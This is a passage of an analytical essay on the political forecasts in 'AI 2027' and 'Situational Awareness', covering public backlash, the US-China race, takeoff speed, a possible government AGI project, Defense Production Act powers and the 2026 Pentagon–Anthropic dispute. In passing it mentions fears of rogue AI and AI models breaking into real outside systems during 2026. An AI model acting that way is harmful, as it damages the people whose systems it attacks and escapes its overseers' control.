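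Within a year of the team's reply, and before Anthropic announced Mythos, AI had passed climate change, the issue the team had chosen as its benchmark. This suggests that the team picked a benchmark that would soon be too low. It doesn't refute the 4% figure, because ranking an issue on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and an issue can overtake climate change without getting four times as many mentions.

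Harms expects AI companies to be more popular than OpenBrain is in the story, and the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. On popularity, AI Futures Project replies that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 in spring 2025 and will only get worse as people start losing jobs. OpenBrain's −35% in July 2027 is the best-supported political number in the scenario, because it is only 11 points lower and the team allows more than two years for the fall.

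The explanation for OpenBrain's approval rating is less convincing than the rating itself. If job losses drive approval down, OpenBrain should be least popular when those losses are accelerating, but in the slowdown ending its approval recovers at just that point.

In its reply, the team doesn't directly address Harms's other point, about a public that doesn't take AI seriously. People can dislike AI without taking it seriously. In the Blue Rose survey, 69% thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful and 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial, yet people ranked 28 other issues above AI. Someone who believes that superintelligence would be a disaster but isn't coming has little reason to write to a senator about it.

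AI Explained expects more alarm than the team does, and Harms expects less. The team's forecast falls between them, which is mildly reassuring but isn't evidence that the timing is right. On the grades used for political steps, the approval figure and the low starting point in Gallup's poll are based on measured data. The 4% also depends on a guess about how AI will compare with climate change, and the 20% is stipulated.

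### The race with China

Secrecy and inertia could only explain a late backlash. When it does arrive, in October 2027, the White House is already convinced that it can't afford to slow down:

1. Officials believe that the country with the best AI will be able to overpower the other.
2. China is so close behind that a pause would hand it the lead.
3. Neither a treaty nor sabotage would hold China back in time.
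4. Officials fear losing to China more than they fear the voters.
5. So they carry on, and offer people help with losing their jobs.

To support the first of these beliefs, the team has fictional defence officials ask in August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Real officials might well think this way, especially if the companies briefing them did too, and the argument works even if the belief is false.

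AI 2027 is more precise about how close China is. In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent's AI makes research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times faster. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain alone has 20%. These figures draw on the AI Futures Project's work on computing power, so this part of the argument has better support than most of the politics.

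But the same figures also weaken the case against a pause, because a country with more computing power can make up some lost time. In the slowdown ending, the merger gives OpenBrain five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and it regains its lead within a few months. The officials who vote to continue don't know that this would work, but they drew up the merger plan themselves in August. Since they have a way to pause without losing, their vote makes sense only if they overlook it or think it too risky.

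AI 2027 also dismisses a treaty very quickly. In October the executives who want to continue call a last-minute deal extreme and unlikely. When China asks for one a month later, the president refuses because America is winning, whereas in August he kept going because he feared losing. If officials race both when they fear falling behind and when they are confident of staying ahead, the size of the lead explains little of what they do.

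Critics disagree with the team about China, though in different directions. AI Explained thinks the team underestimates the chance that China will match or overtake the United States, which would make officials more afraid. Harms doubts that China will clearly fall behind or that its leaders will suddenly realize they need to catch up. American officials would then have less evidence of a race, although governments have sometimes raced against rivals who weren't competing.

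Harms also thinks it is a mistake to expect basically sane and predictable AI policy from the Trump administration. AI Futures Project concedes that the quality of policy varies wildly, but replies that the administration sometimes takes good advice on AI, since it had just decided to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. In July 2025, however, Nvidia announced that the administration would let it sell the H20 to China again. This counts against both the reply and the race argument, because a government that puts beating China above everything else would be unlikely to allow those sales.

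AI 2027 says least about whether officials would fear China more than they fear voters. It could have cited the election calendar, since no federal general election falls during the intelligence explosion and the president in the story isn't running again. But his vice president is running, and most members of Congress will face voters in 2028, so their party could pressure him if it expected to lose badly.

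The race argument has a clear mechanism, backed by estimates of Chinese computing power. The claim that the president would ignore the public because China is close is a judgement about one person's priorities. The team seems to find that judgement difficult too, since only two switched votes separate its endings, and DeepCent is equally close behind in both.

### Speed

The argument from speed is the simplest:

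1. AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.
2. Congress, the courts and the voters need longer than that to restrain an industry.
3. So only the executive branch can act in time, and a backlash matters only if it moves the president.

AI Futures Project put most of its research into the first premise. It splits the takeoff into stages, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to a superhuman AI researcher in August, a far better one in November and superintelligence in December. For each stage, it estimates how long human programmers and researchers would take to get there without AI's help, then shortens that estimate according to how much AI speeds up the work.

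Steve Newman, a software engineer, objects in *AI 2027 Is A Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the team relies on an enormous speedup. The team estimates that humans alone would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, but its scenario fits this into roughly a year. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if a fraction *f* of the work still goes at human speed, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times faster.

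If 1% of AI research stays at human speed, a century's worth of it takes at least one year. If 5% does, it takes at least five years, which would include a presidential election and at least one set of midterms. Small disagreements about how much of AI research resists automation therefore lead to very different expectations about whether voters get a say.

The team endorses a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. Greenblatt asks readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than a human. The copies could do all the different tasks in mathematics, so none would stay at human speed. AI that is better than the best human researchers would have the same advantage. Greenblatt accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research. He suspects that much better judgement about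 which experiments to run could make the same chips over a hundred times more useful, but calls this the important open question.

The reply is more convincing for the later stages, when AI already surpasses the best researchers at everything, than for the first months after March 2027, when humans still supply much of the judgement. Philip of AI Explained expects delays around then. He thinks AI will beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but that specialist companies will hold on to private data it would need to become superhuman in their fields. He also finds 80% reliability, one of the thresholds in the team's forecast, shockingly low for AI that must act entirely on its own.

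In a footnote on takeoff, AI Futures Project writes that if the superhuman coder arrived later than March 2027, its takeoff forecasts would also get longer, because a slow start would be a sign that the later stages are hard too. The team's median dates for AGI were later than 2027 even when it published the story. Its forecasts and reasoning therefore imply that politicians would typically have more time than they do in the story, both before and during the intelligence explosion.

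The only support for the second premise is the footnote that dismisses Congress and the courts. AI 2027 gives no figures for how long Congress takes to pass a law in an emergency, and the scenario's own COVID-style payments to displaced workers are a counterexample. Congress passed the first of the real pandemic payments in March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. Handing out money is much easier than restraining a company that the president supports, so the team could be right that Congress would fail to restrain one. But Congress would then fail more because of who opposes the law than because it is slow.

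The team's argument is stronger for measures that only make AI more expensive. The newsletter writer Azeem Azhar calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge data centre by 15–17%. AI Futures Project didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the computing power behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so the delay would probably be no more than a few months. At that rate, a 17% rise in cost would delay progress by about six weeks, and a doubling by six months. The same would apply to a tax on data centres or higher electricity prices, which are among the easier measures for an angry public to win. A legal limit on the size of training runs would be different, because a company couldn't get past it by spending more.

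The speed argument rests on a carefully researched premise about AI and an almost unresearched one about Congress, so readers should trust its conclusion only as far as they trust the premise about Congress. The other arguments also depend on speed. Private demonstrations only have to satisfy investors for a year. OpenBrain's secrets only have to last until rivals catch up, and the team puts those rivals three to nine months behind. Poll results that barely change in one year could change a lot in five, and diplomats who can't agree on a treaty in a month might manage it in three years. The team thinks the progress of 2027 could plausibly take five times as long, so it should be much less confident that the backlash will come too late than that it will come.

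## Why does Situational Awareness expect a government AGI project?

Like *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that Washington will react late to AI, but it also predicts that the reaction will be enormous. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and calls it inevitable. He expects the leading companies to merge into it, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to finish the work in a secure facility.

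### How the government wakes up

The forecast runs roughly as follows:

1. Each generation of AI is more shocking than the last. By 2025 or 2026, models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office jobs.
2. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow.
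3. Frightening demonstrations convince them that AI will decide wars. An AI might help a novice make a bioweapon, for example, or hack critical systems on its own.
4. China probably starts a formidable AGI effort, and American officials may discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies.
5. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre, and people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI.
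6. The government takes charge between late 2026 and 2028. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

The government's reaction is endogenous and has a stated mechanism, since each step results from AI progress or the rivalry it causes. The last step needs the most support because frightened officials could also regulate AI, buy it or ban it. Aschenbrenner therefore spends most of the chapter arguing that only a government project would be adequate.

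Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so he sees building it as defence work, whoever does it. He thinks a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government without the cooperation of staff, most of whom AI would have replaced. He also doesn't trust the companies' own checks. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

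Espionage is another reason to expect a government project. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably couldn't stop a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of data centres. He thinks this reason alone would be enough, and that the discovery of Chinese spies is fairly likely to be a major part of what triggers the project.

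Aschenbrenner's last worry is that competition would make companies rush through the intelligence explosion. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he compares the year of the explosion to fighting a war. Someone would have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China might be catching up.

### What he predicts and what he recommends

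Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". But the reasons above are arguments that the government *should* take over. They support a forecast only if officials come to agree with him in time to act. He is sure they will, although he also calls Washington dysfunctional and expects it to be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

Situational Awareness treats a government AGI project as inevitable, which is also hard to reconcile with its timeline. It calls AGI by 2027 only "strikingly plausible", and the government can't react on schedule if the shocks that would prompt it to act come late. The project can only be inevitable if AI companies get close to superintelligence.

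Aschenbrenner recommends that the government start The Project a couple of years early, that the Senate confirm key officials, and that allied democracies join. He leaves open whether The Project will be competent, so a reader could accept the forecast and still dread the result. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless project might damage national security more than the status quo does.

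Aschenbrenner allows for outright nationalisation but expects "a more suave orchestration". The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. They would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He cites as a precedent the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The precedent is weak because those companies promised things like safety testing, a much smaller concession than giving up their independence.

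A looser arrangement is easier to bring about but resolves fewer of the concerns that Situational Awareness raises. For example, a defence contract could require vetting and guards, but it wouldn't by itself take command away from the chief executive.

### How far the analogies carry

Aschenbrenner draws on his memory of Covid. In late February 2020 he could see a pandemic coming while New York's mayor was telling people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. This is good evidence that Congress can spend trillions quickly, but weaker evidence that it would spend them on The Project. The pandemic money went to households and businesses in every district after people had begun to die, whereas money for The Project would go to data centres for an industry many voters dislike.

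Situational Awareness bases its prediction mainly on an analogy with the Manhattan Project. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that an atomic bomb was possible, and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. A committee followed, but it did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

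Aschenbrenner thinks the government acted in December 1941 once most scientists believed an atomic bomb could be built, and that it won't need a war to act on AI. But the United States also entered the Second World War that month, so the episode can't show that scientific consensus would have been enough in peacetime.

Germany, the rival the Americans feared, had also dropped out of the race. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), partly because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years. This supports Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project, since it shows that a government can keep racing after its rival has stopped, but it weakens his recommendation of one, since the race may be unnecessary.

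Ownership is a bigger difference. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that AI's main actors, intellectual property and investment are all private. The government built the bomb's factories, but it would have to take AI over from its private owners. It also has less reason to pay. At their peaks the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today, so $1 trillion from Congress would pay for ten such years. The New Atlantis compares that $100 billion to the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's private data-centre venture.

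The Manhattan Project's security record is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works, including Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let key ideas about AI leak, leaving rivals close behind. If so, The Project might fail to provide the security that is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report sympathetic to his security argument, also concedes that such a project wouldn't be easy to set up or secure.

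The nuclear chain of command is also not an obvious model of checks and balances. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Aschenbrenner wants to keep superintelligence out of the hands of one chief executive, but his model still gives the final decision to one person, an elected president.

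Situational Awareness uses Boeing to argue that civilian uses of AI would survive a government project. Boeing built bombers for the military, then used the technology in the 707 airliner. With AI the order is reversed, because companies already sell their best models to the public. The Project would have to take later models off the market, which would upset many customers.

For the international side of the project, Aschenbrenner cites the secret nuclear pact Churchill and Roosevelt made in 1943 (the Quebec Agreement) and Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. He proposes that countries outside the alliance share the benefits of superintelligence if they give up building their own. Hatz's review notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to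 lock in American dominance. China could easily see Aschenbrenner's offer the same way.

### Fear of rivals, with hardly any voters

Voters play almost no part in the chapter. Congress provides money, and its members become angry about Chinese spies, but nobody tries to stop The Project or loses an election over it. The forecast covers the 2028 presidential election, yet Aschenbrenner says only that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration". AI agents automate office work in 2027 and 2028, but office workers don't protest.

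In AI 2027, by contrast, the public fears unemployment and rogue AI, while the White House also worries about China. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the government reacts mainly to China. This makes the forecast simpler, but it leaves out people who might stop Congress from paying for data centres they don't want, or demand government control for their own reasons. By June 2026 Donald Trump was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Like Aschenbrenner, Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, but he wants to take it away from American oligarchs to protect people's jobs and freedom.

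### Would anyone invest in a company the government will take?

Leicht argues in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* that the forecast undermines itself. It depends on private investors spending unprecedented sums on AI, but they would have little reason to do so if success brings foreign spies and then a government takeover. To illustrate, if investors saw a 75% chance of a takeover that would leave them a fifth of the profits, their expected profit would fall to 25% + (75% × 20%), or 40% of what it would otherwise be.

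There is a partial answer in Aschenbrenner's own account. Defence contractors make money, and he expects the AI companies to sell civilian versions of superintelligence once the danger has passed. He also thought that only a few hundred people saw what was coming, and investors who don't expect The Project won't fear it. Chipmakers and power companies get paid whoever owns the AI. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) describes how Aschenbrenner's fund bet on these suppliers and points out that his policy advocacy could raise the value of his investments.

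Investors have kept putting money in so far, but this may only be because they don't believe the forecast. If they started to believe it, they would hesitate just when the largest computing clusters needed to be paid for. The forecast would then depend on Congress providing trillions, which is less well supported.

Leicht's second objection is that officials must act late enough to have no doubts about AI, but early enough to gather the research into one project before the final sprint. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead to superintelligence in less than a year. In 1941, getting from the British report to a full-scale American effort took about nine months, and that was only the start of the work. By Aschenbrenner's own precedent, a government that acted only when AGI arrived would have very little time left. He accepts that when the government would act is an open question, and argues that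 a late start would be far more chaotic. This answers doubts about whether officials would intervene at all, but not about whether The Project would build superintelligence.

Leicht suggests that companies could also adapt by holding their models just below the level that would alarm officials, hiding progress, or lobbying against interference. The incidents of 2026 showed that companies do sometimes disclose alarming behaviour, though some disclosures came months late.

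In August 2024 Trent Kannegieter wrote for Lawfare that claims of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection has lost force because such short timelines are now much less unusual, and the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update gives AGI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. The doubtful part of Situational Awareness's forecast is increasingly its political predictions.

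### Two years of results

In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), a forum writer called Edison graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. Three were on track, all about AI's abilities, computing power or investment. One was wrong, two were too early to judge, and two were open, including The Project. The tally is a rough guide at best, because Edison runs a website that tracks these predictions and, by Edison's own estimate, AI wrote over 30% of the post.

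Edison marks one prediction as wrong, that open-source models would fade. By mid-2026, Chinese open-source models were three to six months behind the best American models. If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model within months, locking down the laboratories only delays rivals' access to the technology. Aschenbrenner could answer that a few months will matter enormously during an intelligence explosion.

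Dubach's longer review, with evidence up to May 2026, finds the same split. Aschenbrenner predicted that models would soon master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the top score he knew of was 60%. By May 2026 one model had scored 94.3%. On the political predictions, Dubach finds no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" The Trump administration has since approved large sales of advanced chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

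Dubach concludes that stories with specific dates work well for regular processes, such as the growth of computing power, and badly for elections and coalitions. That is probably right, but the comparison slightly favors the technical predictions, because many of them were due by 2026, while the deadline for The Project is 2028. The chip sales are stronger evidence, because the government moved in the opposite direction from the forecast.

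Events in 2026 also partly tested this mechanism. AI models broke into real outside systems, which is close to one of Aschenbrenner's examples of a frightening demonstration, but the companies remained separate. He could say that the harm was too small to count. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that technology executives signed an accord on 29 September after a White House summit, which is the nearest thing to a voluntary agreement. Trump praised it as a "morally binding" pact for self-regulation, according to Deadline, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Self-regulation leaves the companies with the control that Aschenbrenner expects them to give up.

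### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the federal programme that sounds most like The Project. Dubach notes that the order explicitly invokes the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Earlier, in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

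Genesis aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, laboratories and datasets to AI systems for research on energy, science and national security. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, told Axios that the goals include reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercial fusion plants in the 2030s (*What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Genesis doesn't merge the AI companies or put them under government command.

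The Genesis Mission is also small. Several agencies are contributing, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). Even if they spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending in today's terms. Gil still wants Congress to provide more research money and pass a law making the programme permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), whereas the legislators in Aschenbrenner's scenario are far more eager.

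The term "super intelligence" on government websites can mislead, because a September 2026 order simply substituted it for "artificial intelligence", as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Energy Department used the new term in October, when it announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science" that brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using the old term in December.

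Genesis is therefore modest evidence for Aschenbrenner's prediction. It shows that a president will invoke the Manhattan Project and that national laboratories can work with AI companies. Both would make The Project easier to start, but they don't make the companies much more likely to join.

### What would count as The Project

"Some form of government AGI project" is vague enough that people could disagree in 2028 about whether the prediction came true. If a large defence contract counts, it may already have, since Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the details of the prediction set a stricter standard.

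| Feature | Aschenbrenner's forecast | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build AGI, then superintelligence | Genesis applies AI to science |
| Companies | Leading developers merge, more or less voluntarily | Still competitors |
| Money | Trillions from Congress | $5 billion for Genesis; private investors pay for the largest AI data centres |
| Researchers | A few hundred in a secure facility | No public sign of such a move |
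| Allies | A formal coalition of democracies | A $1 billion Genesis partnership with Japan |

A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the US government has the final say over how the leading developers train and use their most capable models, in a programme meant to produce AGI or superintelligence. The companies could keep their names and shareholders. A government stake in the companies wouldn't count without that authority, and neither would ordinary contracts or safety tests. The merger in AI 2027's slowdown ending would meet this test, because its Oversight Committee controls what the AI may do.

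If the project were secret, the public might not learn right away whether the prediction had come true. Even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, as Aschenbrenner points out, but nobody could hide trillions of dollars in appropriations for long. If the government stepped in only after a company had built superintelligence, Aschenbrenner would be right that officials won't leave it in private hands but wrong that The Project will build it.

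## Could the US government take over AI companies as the scenarios describe?

OpenBrain consents to most of the control that the US government gains in *AI 2027*, and American law lets a company consent to a great deal. The November 2027 merger would be harder to carry out. The president closes five companies' AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to a competitor, and no law clearly lets him do that if the owners refuse. In 2026 one AI company refused a much smaller government demand and then sued.

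### From contracts to seizure

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government is unlikely to put AI development under a single government project. They expected officials to control private companies in many separate ways, and to tighten that control as fears about national security grew, until regulation was hard to distinguish from nationalisation. The scenarios cover most of the range from regulation to nationalisation.

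| Form of control | What makes it lawful | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | A contract | The Pentagon hires OpenBrain in late 2026 |
| Purchase with conditions | A contract and the rules for classified work | Security clearances in May 2027; Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing |
| Joint management | A contract that the company accepts | Oversight Committee in October 2027; Aschenbrenner's joint venture |
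| Orders to supply, stop or share | A statute such as the Defense Production Act (DPA) | Merger in November 2027 |
| Seizure or state ownership | A statute, with compensation | An option in the memo of February 2027, which the president rejects |

AI Futures Project describes the Pentagon contract as an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract exempt from most procurement rules. It carries a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order.

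Companies have sometimes given the government a say in how they are run in exchange for something only it could grant. To do classified work, an American company with a foreign owner may have to let US citizens approved by the Pentagon exercise the owner's voting rights. In June 2025 Nippon Steel won permission to buy U.S. Steel by giving the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto some plant closures, among other things. OpenBrain also wants a lot from the government, including protection from spies and a president who will resist its rivals' demands for regulation. The Oversight Committee is therefore plausible as a bargain, although its power to vote to switch off the company's most important product goes well beyond these precedents.

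It is odd, though, that employees' protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. Most of the staff have been unable to contribute anything useful since June, because AI does the research better, so a strike would do OpenBrain little harm. Employees could still embarrass the White House or leak more documents, but AI Futures Project doesn't give either as the reason.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

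Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. Under its most familiar power, the president can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders, at its normal price. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these orders a year, mostly without dispute.

The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can make a company stop producing something or divert its facilities to another purpose. Presidents have rarely used this power since the Korean War. In April 2020 emergency officials used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

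Competitors who worked together on defence production could normally face antitrust lawsuits. The Defense Production Act protects them if they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. This protection would help AI companies share security methods or spare computing power, but it doesn't obviously cover a permanent merger.

The government has already used the Defense Production Act (DPA) on AI companies once. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Requiring reports is a much smaller intervention than moving a data centre's chips to another company.

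A president could probably get much of the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain without buying their chips. A contractor with a priority rating passes that rating on to its suppliers, so OpenBrain's DX rating might let it demand time in other companies' data centres ahead of their own customers. The government could issue allocation orders for the rest of the computing power. The rivals would keep their chips and receive the going rate, but they would have little computing power left to train their own models.

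Shutting down the rivals' projects is more doubtful. The president could order the companies to stop using their chips for AI research, but they would argue that banning research isn't the same as allocating facilities. The forced sale has the weakest basis. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The remaining law lets the president direct how a company uses its facilities, but it doesn't clearly let him choose who owns them.

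Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them. If an expiry date fell at the right time, legislators could weaken the president's position by letting those powers lapse.

### What made earlier takeovers possible

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened weapons production, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills without Congress's approval. The Defense Production Act (DPA) still contained its requisition power, but government lawyers considered the procedure too slow and relied on the president's own constitutional authority. The steel companies sued. Eight weeks after the seizure, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such authority, and he gave the mills back.

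Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in Youngstown v. Sawyer, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of steel mills. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's decisions. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize companies during strikes, which counted against Truman. A president who forced a sale of data centres would have a similar problem, because Congress once provided a power to requisition property and then let it lapse. His legal position would be stronger if he only bought computing time.

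Woodrow Wilson had much better legal support when he took over the railways in December 1917. The United States was at war, and a law of August 1916 let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. The railways were also visibly failing. Freight had piled up on the way to the eastern ports, and the companies had tried to coordinate their trains but failed to clear it. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their average earnings over three earlier years, and promised to return the railways after the war. The owners got them back in 1920.

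AI 2027's merger meets few of these conditions. The United States and China are hacking each other but aren't openly at war, and Congress has passed no law about taking over AI companies. The rivals' data centres are also working normally. The president's problem is that OpenBrain doesn't own them, which is harder to present to a judge as an emergency than a blocked railway. A leaked memo about a dangerous AI might persuade the judge that the government should act, but it would be a poor argument for giving more chips to the company that built the AI.

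The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market price, when it takes private property for public use. This doesn't by itself prevent a takeover, because the owners can usually only sue for the money afterwards. But it does rule out "token payments" unless the owners accept them.

Compensating the owners would be expensive. By late 2025 in the scenario, OpenBrain's data centres have cost $100 billion. The merger raises its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, so it gains one and a half times what it already had. At the 2025 cost, that gain would be worth $150 billion, and all the companies have built much more by November 2027. The owners would also want payment for the AI projects the government had closed. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) put the value of Anthropic alone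 at $380 billion.

### Would five chief executives agree?

AI Futures Project acknowledges these difficulties in a footnote to the contingency plan of August 2027, which says that a forced transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted. The footnote suggests that they could perhaps "be brought in and thereby bought off". By November in the scenario, this has happened, and the whole merger depends on the executives' cooperation.

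A company's resistance can make a takeover awkward. In April 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward out of his office after the retailer defied the government's labour board. The legal dispute over the company outlasted the war.

The scenario gives the executives reasons to agree. They want to stay powerful, they are falling behind, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. In return for their computing power, they get seats on a committee that may soon control the world's most powerful technology. This is a sensible account of what an ambitious person might do, but AI Futures Project cites no precedent, interview or wargame result to show that these incentives would work.

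Getting all five executives to agree is also harder than persuading any one of them. If each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. In practice they would influence one another, and nobody would want to be the last holdout. If a single company did hold out, the president could go ahead with the other four and fight the fifth in court. OpenBrain would then get less computing power than in the story.

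The executives would also be giving away other people's property. In AI 2027, Microsoft, Google and Amazon lead the spending on data centres, and all three have millions of shareholders. A founder might happily exchange a company's chips for influence with the president, but a pension fund that owned shares would gain no such influence. The fund could challenge a sale at a token price in court, even if every chief executive had promised not to sue. The DPA protects companies from damages for complying with its orders, which might defeat some of these claims, but it would give less protection to directors who had voluntarily agreed to a bad price.

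The merger becomes much more believable with full compensation. The railway owners accepted federal control with a guaranteed income, and the government could make a similar offer to AI companies' investors. But Congress would probably have to provide a lot of money for that, and Congress plays no part in the merger.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the 2026 dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief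 executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance laws weren't written with AI in mind.

The two restrictions were only terms in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. Even so, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to what he regarded as a supplier's veto over the military.

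On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since using the DPA implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the supply chain label implied that it was a danger. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that the military would use Anthropic's tools "if they want to or not", according to Michigan Public (2026).

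Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, one of his under secretaries was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that they were "very close".

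Hegseth's threat was an early sign that officials would consider using the Defense Production Act against an AI company. In AI 2027, the White House includes the Act in a contingency plan in August 2027. The actual Pentagon raised it openly 18 months earlier. The scenario correctly anticipated which law officials would consider, but Hegseth wanted to make one company serve the military, not to combine several companies or speed up their research.

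The threat to use the priority power against Anthropic might not have survived a lawsuit. That power works best for things a company already sells. If the Pentagon only wanted the existing Claude without two contract terms, it could have argued that Anthropic already made the product. But Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described a plan to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs, and retraining Claude would arguably have meant ordering a new product. Hegseth chose the supply chain label instead, so the courts didn't have to settle the question.

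Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two different laws. As Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, one designation rested on a procurement law for the military's sensitive computer systems and the other on a separate supply chain statute. The results differed:

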